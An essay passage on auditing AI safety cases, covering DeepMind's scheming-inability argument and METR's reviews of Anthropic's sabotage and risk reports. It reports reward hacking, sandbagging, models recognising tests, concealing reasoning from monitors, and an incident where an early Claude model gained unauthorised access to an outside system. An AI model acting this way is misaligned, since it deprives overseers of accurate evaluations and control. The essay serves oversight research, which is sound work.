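Still, the reviewers are right that Cotra's work supports a weaker premise. An AI that deliberately fools its overseers must have some idea that they exist. Cotra describes a spectrum of awareness that runs from characters in video games through mice and dogs to schoolchildren. Dogs seem to understand that they are less likely to get into trouble if they steal food while nobody is looking. A fairly low level of awareness may therefore be enough for an AI to break rules covertly, though hardly enough for it to take over the world.

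Ngo and colleagues also describe a spectrum of awareness, from "basic to advanced", without saying where the danger begins. They mention simple digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. The organisms can't have understood much about their situation, so the example suggests that evading a test may require very little awareness.

### Are the reviewers fair to DeepMind?

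The reviewers complain that DeepMind's citation leaves out the failures in Ngo and colleagues' paper that require no situational awareness. One of these is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its developers assign reward. For example, an AI trained to grab a ball with a claw learned instead to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if it had grabbed the ball. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. In a simple game, an agent that had learned to collect keys for opening boxes kept collecting them when it already had more keys than boxes.

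Neither failure did any damage, but Ngo and colleagues also imagine a model trained to make money on the stock market. It might learn to manipulate prices illegally, which could cause a flash crash (a sudden, severe fall in prices). They give this example before they introduce situational awareness. So a paper that DeepMind cites for its premise contains a possible counter-example to that premise.

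These examples count against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, but much less against a claim limited to scheming. The claw was not covertly pursuing a goal, and a model that deceives other traders doesn't have to hide anything from its owners. DeepMind could accept all these examples and still hold that scheming requires awareness. The reviewers make this distinction when they discuss Cotra, where they blame the wording of the top claim and not the source, and they should have made it again for Ngo and colleagues.

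The reviewers also overstate one source themselves. They write that the papers by Berglund and Laine and their colleagues show that situational awareness is real, measurable and apparently greater in larger models. But Berglund and colleagues tested only what they call out-of-context reasoning. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and asked the models to reply as Pangolin would, without mentioning German. Larger models did better. Berglund and colleagues call this ability a "building block" of situational awareness, and they thought that the basic models of the time had very little situational awareness. This mistake doesn't affect the reviewers' verdict, because the paper gives no danger threshold.

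DeepMind also has a reasonable answer to the complaint about the threshold, which is that experts can disagree about the level of awareness severe harm requires and still agree on a minimum. If one expert thinks it requires moderate awareness and another thinks it requires advanced awareness, both accept that it requires at least basic awareness.

This answer works only if no expert puts the minimum level of awareness below "basic" and everyone means the same thing by "awareness". Under Berglund and colleagues' demanding definition, a model must know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, be able to recognise which stage it is in, and know that all this applies to itself. (They compare a model without this last kind of knowledge to Brad Pitt with amnesia, reading a newspaper story about Brad Pitt without realising that it is about him.) DeepMind's account concerns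 knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking new ones. A model could meet one definition but not the other. The reviewers also say that DeepMind never defines "basic".

### What can expert agreement establish?

Two works by four people do not demonstrate a consensus. DeepMind would need something like a survey that put a precise question to a wide range of experts. Cotra even reports a lack of consensus on a related question, writing that the AI community "does not agree" about whether the training in the story would lead to a takeover. (People who disagree about that could still agree that a scheming AI needs awareness.)

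Agreement is most informative when the experts reached their opinions independently. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and each expert judges such statements correctly 70 per cent of the time. If four experts independently judge it true, the probability that it is true rises to about 97 per cent. If three of them adopted the first one's opinion, the probability is only 70 per cent.

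The works DeepMind cites are not fully independent of one another. Ngo and colleagues take the term "situational awareness" from Cotra, and Berglund and colleagues cite both works when they introduce it. Mikita Balesni and Owain Evans co-wrote both measurement papers. DeepMind's 2025 paper has nine authors, seven of whom also worked on the 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues. This overlap is normal in a small field and no sign of bad faith, but an auditor should not count the works as five separate sources of support.

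The number of supporters matters less for a conceptual argument, because a reader can examine the reasoning directly. Such reasoning can show how one idea depends on another, for example that deliberately hiding something from overseers requires some concept of those overseers. It cannot determine how much awareness is dangerous, just as reasoning alone cannot determine the safe dose of a drug. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling their paper a position paper and advising caution about phenomena that nobody has yet "cleanly observed or formalized". In its label, DeepMind expresses more certainty than they do.

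A developer who needs a threshold could ask experts a specific question, such as how little a model could know about its oversight and still sabotage a company's code unnoticed. The experts should answer separately and give reasons, and the developer should publish the full range of answers. Better still, researchers could run experiments that give models different amounts of information about their situation and measure how much they need to sabotage a mock project.

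### "Threat modelling and examples"

The stealth half of Theory 1 depends on DeepMind's premise about human staff. The label implies that formal threat modelling and worked examples support this premise, but the reviewers found neither.

Their appendix credits DeepMind with three informal threat models, about the sabotage of code, research and decisions, which makes the finding a little less stark. But these models describe what a scheming AI might try to do and contain no evidence about whether oversight has stopped human employees, so an auditor should grade them as irrelevant to this premise, even if they are useful elsewhere.

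Examples also could not have established the premise that humans under oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. A list of saboteurs whom companies caught in time would show only that oversight sometimes works. Supporting even the weaker claim that oversight usually works would require counting its failures as well as its successes.

That leaves the comparison of AI with employees, which is an analogy because it applies a conclusion about a familiar case, human staff, to an unfamiliar one. Engineers often use such analogies, and a good one can be strong evidence, but this one needs three premises about oversight and similarity that DeepMind has not established.

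An auditor looking for contrary evidence would find some in the same paper. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests show that current models can sway people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers think these tests measure persuasion more than stealth, but the results still cast doubt on how well people would oversee an AI.

### Carrying the results up the argument

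The reviewers conclude that the literature on awareness supports at most the claim that awareness is a "graded and safety-relevant capability". This claim is too weak to help DeepMind, since a capability can be relevant to safety without being necessary for harm. It is also weaker than what the reviewers concede in their appendix about Cotra. A fairer restatement is that an AI needs some awareness of its overseers to scheme against them.

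With this premise in DeepMind's argument, the top claim has to be limited to scheming. The awareness tests also become less useful. If scheming requires only *some* awareness, a model that fails a test of basic awareness might still have enough to scheme.

The stealth tests matter only if severe harm requires stealth at the level of top humans, and the main support for that is an undefended analogy. The audits therefore show that neither the stealth tests nor the awareness tests have a well-supported link to the top claim. DeepMind could restore the link for the awareness tests by defining "basic" and arguing that scheming is impossible below that level of awareness. To restore it for the stealth tests, DeepMind would need evidence about how well its oversight works.

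### How much of an audit can AI do?

Checking citations by hand is slow, so reviewers will want to use AI for some of it. To test how well this works, Liu and colleagues gave eight language models 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning, each with the citing sentence and the relevant passage from the source. The models had to label each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. The table shows the models' F1 scores when they reasoned before answering. An F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

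| Kind of error | Lowest and highest F1 score |
|---|---|
| The source contains no support for the claim | 0.92–0.99 |
| The citation gets a number wrong | 0.73–0.87 |
| The citation makes a specific finding too general | 0.28–0.53 |
| The citation makes a general finding too specific | 0.17–0.52 |
| The source supports only part of the claim | 0.19–0.43 |

The models are therefore weakest on roughly the errors that matter most in an audit like DeepMind's, where the sources are relevant but support less than the developer needs. None of the nine categories specifically covers citing a work about what is sufficient for harm as if it were about what is necessary, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model would have caught the problem with Cotra's story.

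When Liu and colleagues count only whether a model called a citation correct or incorrect, the average F1 score is above 0.9 for every model that reasoned first. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's highest F1 score for the "correct" label, which is 0.86. Both results come from the same answers, so the average over the two labels could not exceed 0.93, but several of the reported averages are higher.

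A real audit is also harder than this test because annotators created most of the test's errors by distorting accurate citations, and the models did not have to find the relevant passage themselves. *Understanding before verifying* discusses an earlier study in which automated checkers did much worse with the original citing sentence and automatically retrieved evidence than with claims and evidence that people had prepared. The system that the paper proposes first identifies which claim the source is supposed to support, as in the first step of the audit, and then looks for evidence.

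There is reason to expect AI models to get better at checking citations. Reasoning before answering raised one model's score on over-generalised citations by 0.36, and the largest of three Qwen models did best overall. But AI also creates new work for auditors. Liu and colleagues cite research that found that nearly 300 papers at major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 each contained at least one invented reference.

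For now, it makes sense for AI to check that sources exist and suggest relevant passages, and for people to do the grading. Baethge and Jergas recommend that two people assess each citation independently. Agreement between assessors averaged 0.73 in the medical studies that measured it, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even careful human auditors will therefore disagree about some citations, and they should publish the passages they relied on so that the developer can challenge their grades.

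## How far do test results support a claim that a model lacks a capability?

DeepMind's argument depends on both Theory 1 and the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness. DeepMind infers this claim from the model's results on sixteen proxy tasks. The inference relies on a second implicit theory, that a model which fails the tasks also lacks the capability when it works inside the company.

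A reviewer has to weigh both the narrow claim that the model lacks the skills the tasks measure and the broad claim that it lacks the capability in deployment. Only the broad claim is useful to the safety case.

### What the sixteen tasks measure

The five stealth tasks cover different kinds of covert behaviour. The last column of the table lists the verdicts from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

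| Stealth task | What it measures | Weight as evidence of inability |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Concealing a forbidden act from later checks | Substantial, because it combines several covert skills |
| Classifier evasion | Getting prohibited content past an automated monitor | Substantial, because the monitor is actively looking |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Breaking rules covertly as part of a long-term strategy | Limited, because a model that plans badly would also fail |
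| Oversight pattern | Responding to patterns in how overseers check | Weak |
| Decision sabotage | Swaying a person's decision without detection | Weak, because it measures persuasion more than stealth |

The reviewers quote a score only for the decision sabotage task, 35 to 56 per cent. In one place they describe this task and the oversight task as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim, and in another as weak evidence against it. The second description is more natural for decision sabotage, because a model's frequent success at influencing people without their noticing is no reason to think that it lacks the ability.

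DeepMind compares the stealth results with those of human volunteers, but admits that these baselines are few and noisy and should be taken with "a pinch of salt". If three out of four people succeed at a task, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Even so, DeepMind's claim is about the stealth of the *best* humans, so a model that clearly does worse than ordinary people falls well short of the threshold.

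The eleven awareness tasks are much less varied. Nine measure whether a model notices that its own settings are preventing it from finishing a job, one involves repairing a broken tool, and one involves finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. In all of them the model works as an agent on a Linux computer, mostly within a single session. A model that understands its situation well could still fail because it gives up too early or handles tools badly. DeepMind also had to choose how many tasks a model may pass before it counts as aware, and it calls its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

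### Confirmation measures

The probability of the claim C given the evidence E, written P(C | E), does not by itself show how much a failed test should change a reviewer's mind. It may be high only because the reviewer already believed the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an invented example in which a program that has passed its tests is 99.49 per cent likely to be correct. The program was already about 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing, and an incorrect program would pass 33 per cent of the time. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is testable, only 13 per cent of incorrect programs pass. The tests are then much better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, but the final probability rises only to 99.85 per cent.

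Confirmation measures separate the contribution of the evidence from what the reviewer believed beforehand. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed one that compares belief in the claim before and after the evidence:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Another comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

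Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Both measures are positive if the evidence supports the claim, zero if it is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim. The fraction inside Good's measure is the likelihood ratio. A reviewer updates their belief in the claim by multiplying its odds by this ratio.

Good's measure is especially useful for inability claims because the reviewer has to consider how often the model would fail the tests even if it had the capability. The following numbers are illustrative, and E is the model's failure on a suite of tests.

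| | Narrow claim: the model lacks the skills this suite tests | Broad claim: the model lacks the capability in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failing if the claim is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of failing if the claim is false | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% | 90% | 61% |
| Keynes's measure (base 10) | 0.26 | 0.09 |

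The difference comes entirely from the second row. A model with the tested skills would rarely fail the tests, so failure is good evidence that a model lacks those skills. A model that would be dangerous in deployment might still fail them 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it needs tools that the testers didn't provide. The same test result raises the probability of the narrow claim from 50 to 90 per cent, but raises that of the broad claim from 50 to only 61 per cent.

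A developer who was already 90 per cent sure of the broad claim would be 93 per cent sure after the tests. The tests would have added only three percentage points, though 93 per cent may look respectable in a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby use playing cards to warn that support for one claim does not automatically carry over to a related one. Suppose someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the probability that the card is red is still one half.

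### The reviewers' grades

Two of the six reviewers weighed DeepMind's evidence in this way. They used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the tasks is a good guide to lacking the capability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
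| The model lacks the capability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

In DeepMind's diagram, the first claim in the awareness branch is that a model which fails the tasks lacks basic awareness. This is harder to support than the first claim in the stealth branch, which is only that the tasks reflect the ability needed for real scheming.

The broad claims get low grades mainly because of the gap between the tested model and the deployed one. DeepMind has not shown that the test setup gives the model as much help as the deployed system does. The reviewers go further and say that DeepMind tested the model alone, without the tools, memory and accumulated context it would have at work. That is slightly overstated, since their own description of the awareness tasks has the model working as an agent with access to files.

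The narrowness of the awareness suite matters too. Suppose, again for illustration, that failing any one task has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for the broad claim. Eleven independent failures would raise a reviewer's confidence from 50 per cent to more than 99 per cent, but three would raise it only to about 80 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby show more generally that further evidence helps most when, given the evidence so far, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Once a model has failed eight variations on a task, its failure on a ninth is expected and so adds little support.

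The reviewers give three reasons for publishing grades instead of numbers: the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and the main disagreements are about whether the tasks measure the right thing and whether the results carry over to deployment. The third reason is the most important. Someone who thinks the tasks are unrealistic will put the probability that a capable model fails them at 0.6 or more, and someone who trusts them will put it at 0.1, so the formula's result only restates each person's opinion of the tasks.

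This may be why the two reviewers found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers only if time permits. Grades are imprecise, though, because readers can't tell how weak "weak" is. If the reviewers had published the range of likelihood ratios they considered plausible, DeepMind could have seen exactly where it disagreed.

### How doubt adds up

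Once a reviewer has some confidence in each piece of evidence, they must decide how much confidence to place in the whole argument. In the seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case, 95 per cent confidence overall requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues also considered a case with lower confidence: 48 per cent that the developer detects new attacks in time, 81 per cent that it revises the safety case in time, and 56 per cent that it then shuts the system down in time.

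Multiplying these gives about 22 per cent. A more cautious rule, the sum of doubts, subtracts the total doubt about the parts from 100 per cent. It holds even if the parts are not independent. Here the doubts of 52, 19 and 44 per cent add up to 115, so the rule does not guarantee any confidence.

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantified confidence negatively and only one positively. They also cite a study in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposed methods. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from every method by changing the numbers in the inventors' own examples.

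In one of these examples, the argument is that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list is complete from 85 to 0.01 per cent, confidence that the system is safe fell only from about 89 to 86 per cent. Some methods also average the confidence in the sub-claims, so a developer can raise the result without any new evidence. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten smaller sub-claims, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

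In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method meant to avoid such results. They no longer recommend multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low values for any large argument, almost regardless of its content. Their new rule depends on how the sub-claims work together. The table shows the rule applied to three sub-claims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

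| How the sub-claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using confidence in each given the earlier ones | 76% (if the later two are 89% and 95%) |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average | 85% |
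| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore give a total anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent, and a reviewer needs to know how the sub-claims are related before trusting it. For the seven-day example, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication is exactly right, because each activity depends on the success of the one before.

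Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that nobody should calculate confidence until reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. A list of hazards that is almost certainly incomplete would fail at that earlier stage. This is a good answer for extreme cases, but it doesn't settle how confident a reviewer must be in a sub-claim before calling it true. Graydon and Holloway also objected that people who invent methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments, and Bloomfield and Rushby's defence also consists of examples.

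In one of those examples, favourable extra evidence makes the engineers less confident. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts, 5 per cent and 10 per cent, leaves 0.5 per cent doubt, or 99.5 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and arrive at 89.5 per cent. But testing alone had already justified 95 per cent. If the two methods turn out not to be independent, the sensible response is to fall back on the better one.

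DeepMind also uses "or" to combine two separate reasons. If confidence in each broad claim is the illustrative 61 per cent, the doubt about each is 39 per cent. Multiplying the doubts gives about 15 per cent, which leaves 85 per cent confidence that the model lacks at least one capability, provided no single cause could invalidate both groups of tests. The reviewers did not try to calculate confidence in the whole case because too many defeaters were unresolved.

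### When models recognise tests

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, could make both groups unreliable. DeepMind lists it as a limitation, but the reviewers argue that its safety case still treats the results as reliable and that this reasoning is circular. A misaligned model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the means and a motive to fail tests for it, so trusting the failures means assuming that the model lacks this awareness.

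Good's measure can be used to calculate how much sandbagging, or failing on purpose, weakens the evidence. In the illustration, a model with the tested skills failed 10 per cent of the time. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that such a model would sandbag, its total chance of failing is 28 per cent, and the likelihood ratio for the narrow claim drops from 9.5 to 3.4. With a 50 per cent chance of sandbagging, the ratio is 1.7, and the narrow claim has hardly more support than the broad one had.

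The reviewers go too far when they criticise DeepMind for lacking a "proof" that no sandbagging occurred. Behavioural tests can't provide one, because a model that lacks a skill and a model that hides it may behave identically. DeepMind could still have tried to make sandbagging less likely or easier to detect, and the reviewers say it used no technique to do either.

Such techniques are still immature. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* describes research in which two kinds of extra training failed to bring out abilities that models were hiding. The researchers had locked these abilities behind a password, so sandbagging that arises naturally may be harder or easier to find.

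Sandbagging is easier for a model that can recognise a test. DeepMind lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the possible reasons for misleadingly low scores. A model that suspects a test need not change its behaviour, and suspicion is useful to a scheming model only if it is rarer in real work. If a model suspected a test in 95 per cent of its tests and 90 per cent of its real tasks, its suspicion would barely help it tell the two apart. If the figure for real tasks were 5 per cent, suspicion would be about nineteen times as likely in a test, and the model could use it to decide when to behave. A reviewer should therefore ask for both rates.

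As models become more capable, the inability argument could become harder to use in two ways.

The first problem is with DeepMind's awareness tests. A model that correctly suspects it is being evaluated is aware of something important about its situation. If such a model failed these tests, it would be close to a counter-example to the theory that failure shows a lack of basic awareness. Whether it was a full counter-example would depend on what "basic" means, which DeepMind has not defined. DeepMind could rely on the stealth tests alone, but it would then lose the benefit of having two separate reasons for its conclusion.

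The reviewers say the stealth tests have a limited shelf life, because a sufficiently stealthy model can defeat them. A low score could then mean that the model has either very little stealth or a great deal, and DeepMind has no way of noticing when its tests reach that point.

A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a capability might argue instead that its monitors would catch the model misbehaving. The monitor is typically another AI agent that reviews the model's actions and the reasoning text the model uses to plan them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But the monitoring argument is becoming harder to make. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, define monitorability as the degree to which overseers can catch a model's undesirable behaviour. In pre-deployment tests, they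 found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### How DeepMind could strengthen the inference

The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either test the whole deployed system or limit its claim to the model it tested. They also want more varied awareness tasks, some running over several sessions, and an explicit argument for why failure on the tasks predicts failure in deployment.

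Good's measure depends most on how often a model *with* the capability would fail the tests, which DeepMind has not estimated. Researchers could estimate this by building models that have the capability and running the suite on them. For instance, they could train models on detailed facts about their own deployment, and confirm before testing that the models can use those facts in a realistic mock company. If 18 out of 20 such models passed, failing the suite would be fairly strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. If only 8 passed, there would be good reason to doubt the proxy theory. The experiment would be most informative if some of the models also had a reason to hide what they knew.

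## What can reviewers test when the developer gives them inside access?

DeepMind's reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents, so they often could not check whether the conditions behind an inference held. For example, they could object that Gemini might have failed tests on purpose, but they could not ask what DeepMind had seen during training. METR has been able to ask Anthropic such questions. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its Claude models, usually with access to internal material. The reports are not formal safety cases, but they also argue from evidence, through a few main claims, to a conclusion about risk.

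### The 2025 pilot

The first report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions.

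For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, which assurance theories call preconditions, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. METR asked whether anyone had trained the model to conceal an ability, whether the model had ever sandbagged during training, and whether Anthropic had penalised it for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting.

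The question about the chain of thought was the most useful. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the idea that a model must write down any complicated plan, where people or monitors can read it. This argument is weaker if training has taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the published report could not have discovered this.

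METR accepted the claim about complex tasks and mostly accepted the other two. It mainly objected that a model might conceal bad motives by habit, without reasoning about concealment. The model might also learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than the company thought. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

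Anthropic (2025) edited its report after sending the main draft out for review on August 20. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

Even with inside access, METR could not verify everything. It wanted private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had held only one by the time it published. It also could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind the company's models had grown.

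### Claude Opus 4.6

METR had stronger objections to the next report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. It also expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial.

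Three of METR's other objections concern theories, although METR does not use the word:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals. A theory that good behaviour carries over between similar models has similarity as a precondition. Anthropic told METR privately what had changed in training, and METR concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for strong assurance.
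- Anthropic expected a result about hidden reasoning in mathematics to generalise, because mathematics should benefit from such reasoning more than most subjects. METR replied that a model deciding whether to cheat might benefit a lot too, since it could earn the reward without alerting a monitor.
- Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusion would also cover later models. METR said that one was missing, namely that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. In a safety case, this would be a missing side-claim.

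METR rated only the third of these as significant. It rates issues by how much they affect the report's conclusion, which is sensible for judging one model. But a weak theory that makes little difference in this report can matter a great deal in a later one that has less other evidence for its conclusion.

METR asked Anthropic to investigate how recognising that it is being tested affects the model's behaviour, to monitor more of its internal use, and to develop stricter ways of ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's questions and draft review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues.

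### A conclusion without adequate evidence

To rule out dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and Anthropic had then contacted them to clarify what they meant.

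The survey was also the main evidence in a later Anthropic report on the risk that AI automates research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises the survey at length. The lowest answer employees could choose was a probability below 50 per cent, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 per cent. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, although METR had written in March that all five changed their answers. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

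The report also depended on a theory about what the survey could show. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons. It inferred that if Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, it could not automate research in those fields either. METR thought this inference was probably correct but needed an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing AI's progress across the fields. METR did not investigate further because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

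METR went further with another premise, that the risk is low as long as AI cannot *fully* automate research. It constructed a counter-example of the kind that DeepMind's reviewers used. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still decided what to study, research would not be fully automated, but it might become fast enough to create the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

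METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, yet agreed that the risk was very low. It was right to judge the argument and the conclusion separately. It based its agreement largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk from a model that people already use, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release a new one, because the public hasn't used it yet.

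A clean record also depends on how thoroughly the developer has searched for incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling transcripts for METR in August when it found some that an earlier search had missed. Those transcripts led it to a January incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. METR could not have known about the incident when it reviewed the model in March.

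### Evidence or theories?

METR rates each claim by whether Anthropic has presented the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It therefore mainly tests evidence and conclusions. METR often challenges individual inferences, sometimes very well, but it does not systematically restate them as theories, look for historical counter-examples, or check the cited literature.

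Reviewers without inside access have more reason to concentrate on the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi went through many of these claims using only the public text. One is that Anthropic's threat modelling, which covers eight routes to catastrophe, is sufficient. Zvi objects that ruling out those eight does not rule out others, especially since Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind.

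A reviewer can raise that objection without confidential information. But Zvi found other claims hard to evaluate from outside, particularly those about how Anthropic trains its models. A reviewer with inside access who started with a list of theories and their preconditions could determine whether such claims are true.

### What a reviewer needs

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers give reviewers much more than the argument and the test results. The table lists what reviewers most need to test a theory, with examples from the reviews.

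| The reviewer needs to know | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the argument is structured | To find the steps that depend on a theory | In May 2026, METR had to pick out the main claims itself |
| Which system and deployment it covers | To check whether the theory's preconditions hold | METR's checklist asks about special abilities or tools that it has not heard of |
| How the developer chose its thresholds | To see whether passing a test means what the developer says | A 50 per cent cut-off cannot show that a risk is very low |
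| Why the tests should generalise | To look for cases where they would not | Anthropic generalised from mathematics |
| What would overturn the conclusion | To know which evidence to examine most closely | In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical |

*Lessons from External Review* adds that reviewers should ask which decision the case is meant to support and how long the case remains valid. They should also ask which parts the developer considers weakest, but only after forming their own opinion, so that the answer does not steer them.

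### Repeated exchange and early rejection

The DeepMind review took about four person-months and produced only one round of criticism. The reviewers spent part of that time on risk pathways and a system model that DeepMind might already have had. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case quickly, on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing material before continuing.

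Early rejection means that the developer has not yet supplied an argument that anyone can properly review, not that the model is dangerous. DeepMind's failure to define "severe harm" would have been a good reason to reject early, because the company could have fixed it in a paragraph.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report went through several rounds in three weeks, while the 2025 review had taken ten. METR received the report on February 11, 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, METR submitted its updated review the next day, and publication followed on March 12.

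Repeated exchanges between reviewer and developer can improve an argument, but they can also hide how weak it was at first. METR (2026) therefore published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the review of the version it first received. The updated review lists the objections METR had dropped and marks those that Anthropic resolved in private correspondence, because the information that satisfied METR may never appear in the public report.

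### Controlled disclosure

Some of the evidence a reviewer needs is confidential. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that a developer state that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Anthropic's early reports came fairly close to this. The February 2026 report had five redactions, but METR had read the redacted passages and could tell the public that they had little influence on its conclusions.

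Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that METR staff were starting to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The misalignment section of the August report received a lighter review on older terms, for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

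On November 5, METR published the results of its deeper access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, because that evidence might help other companies develop AI faster. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it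 differently.

| METR's review | Main non-public material | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
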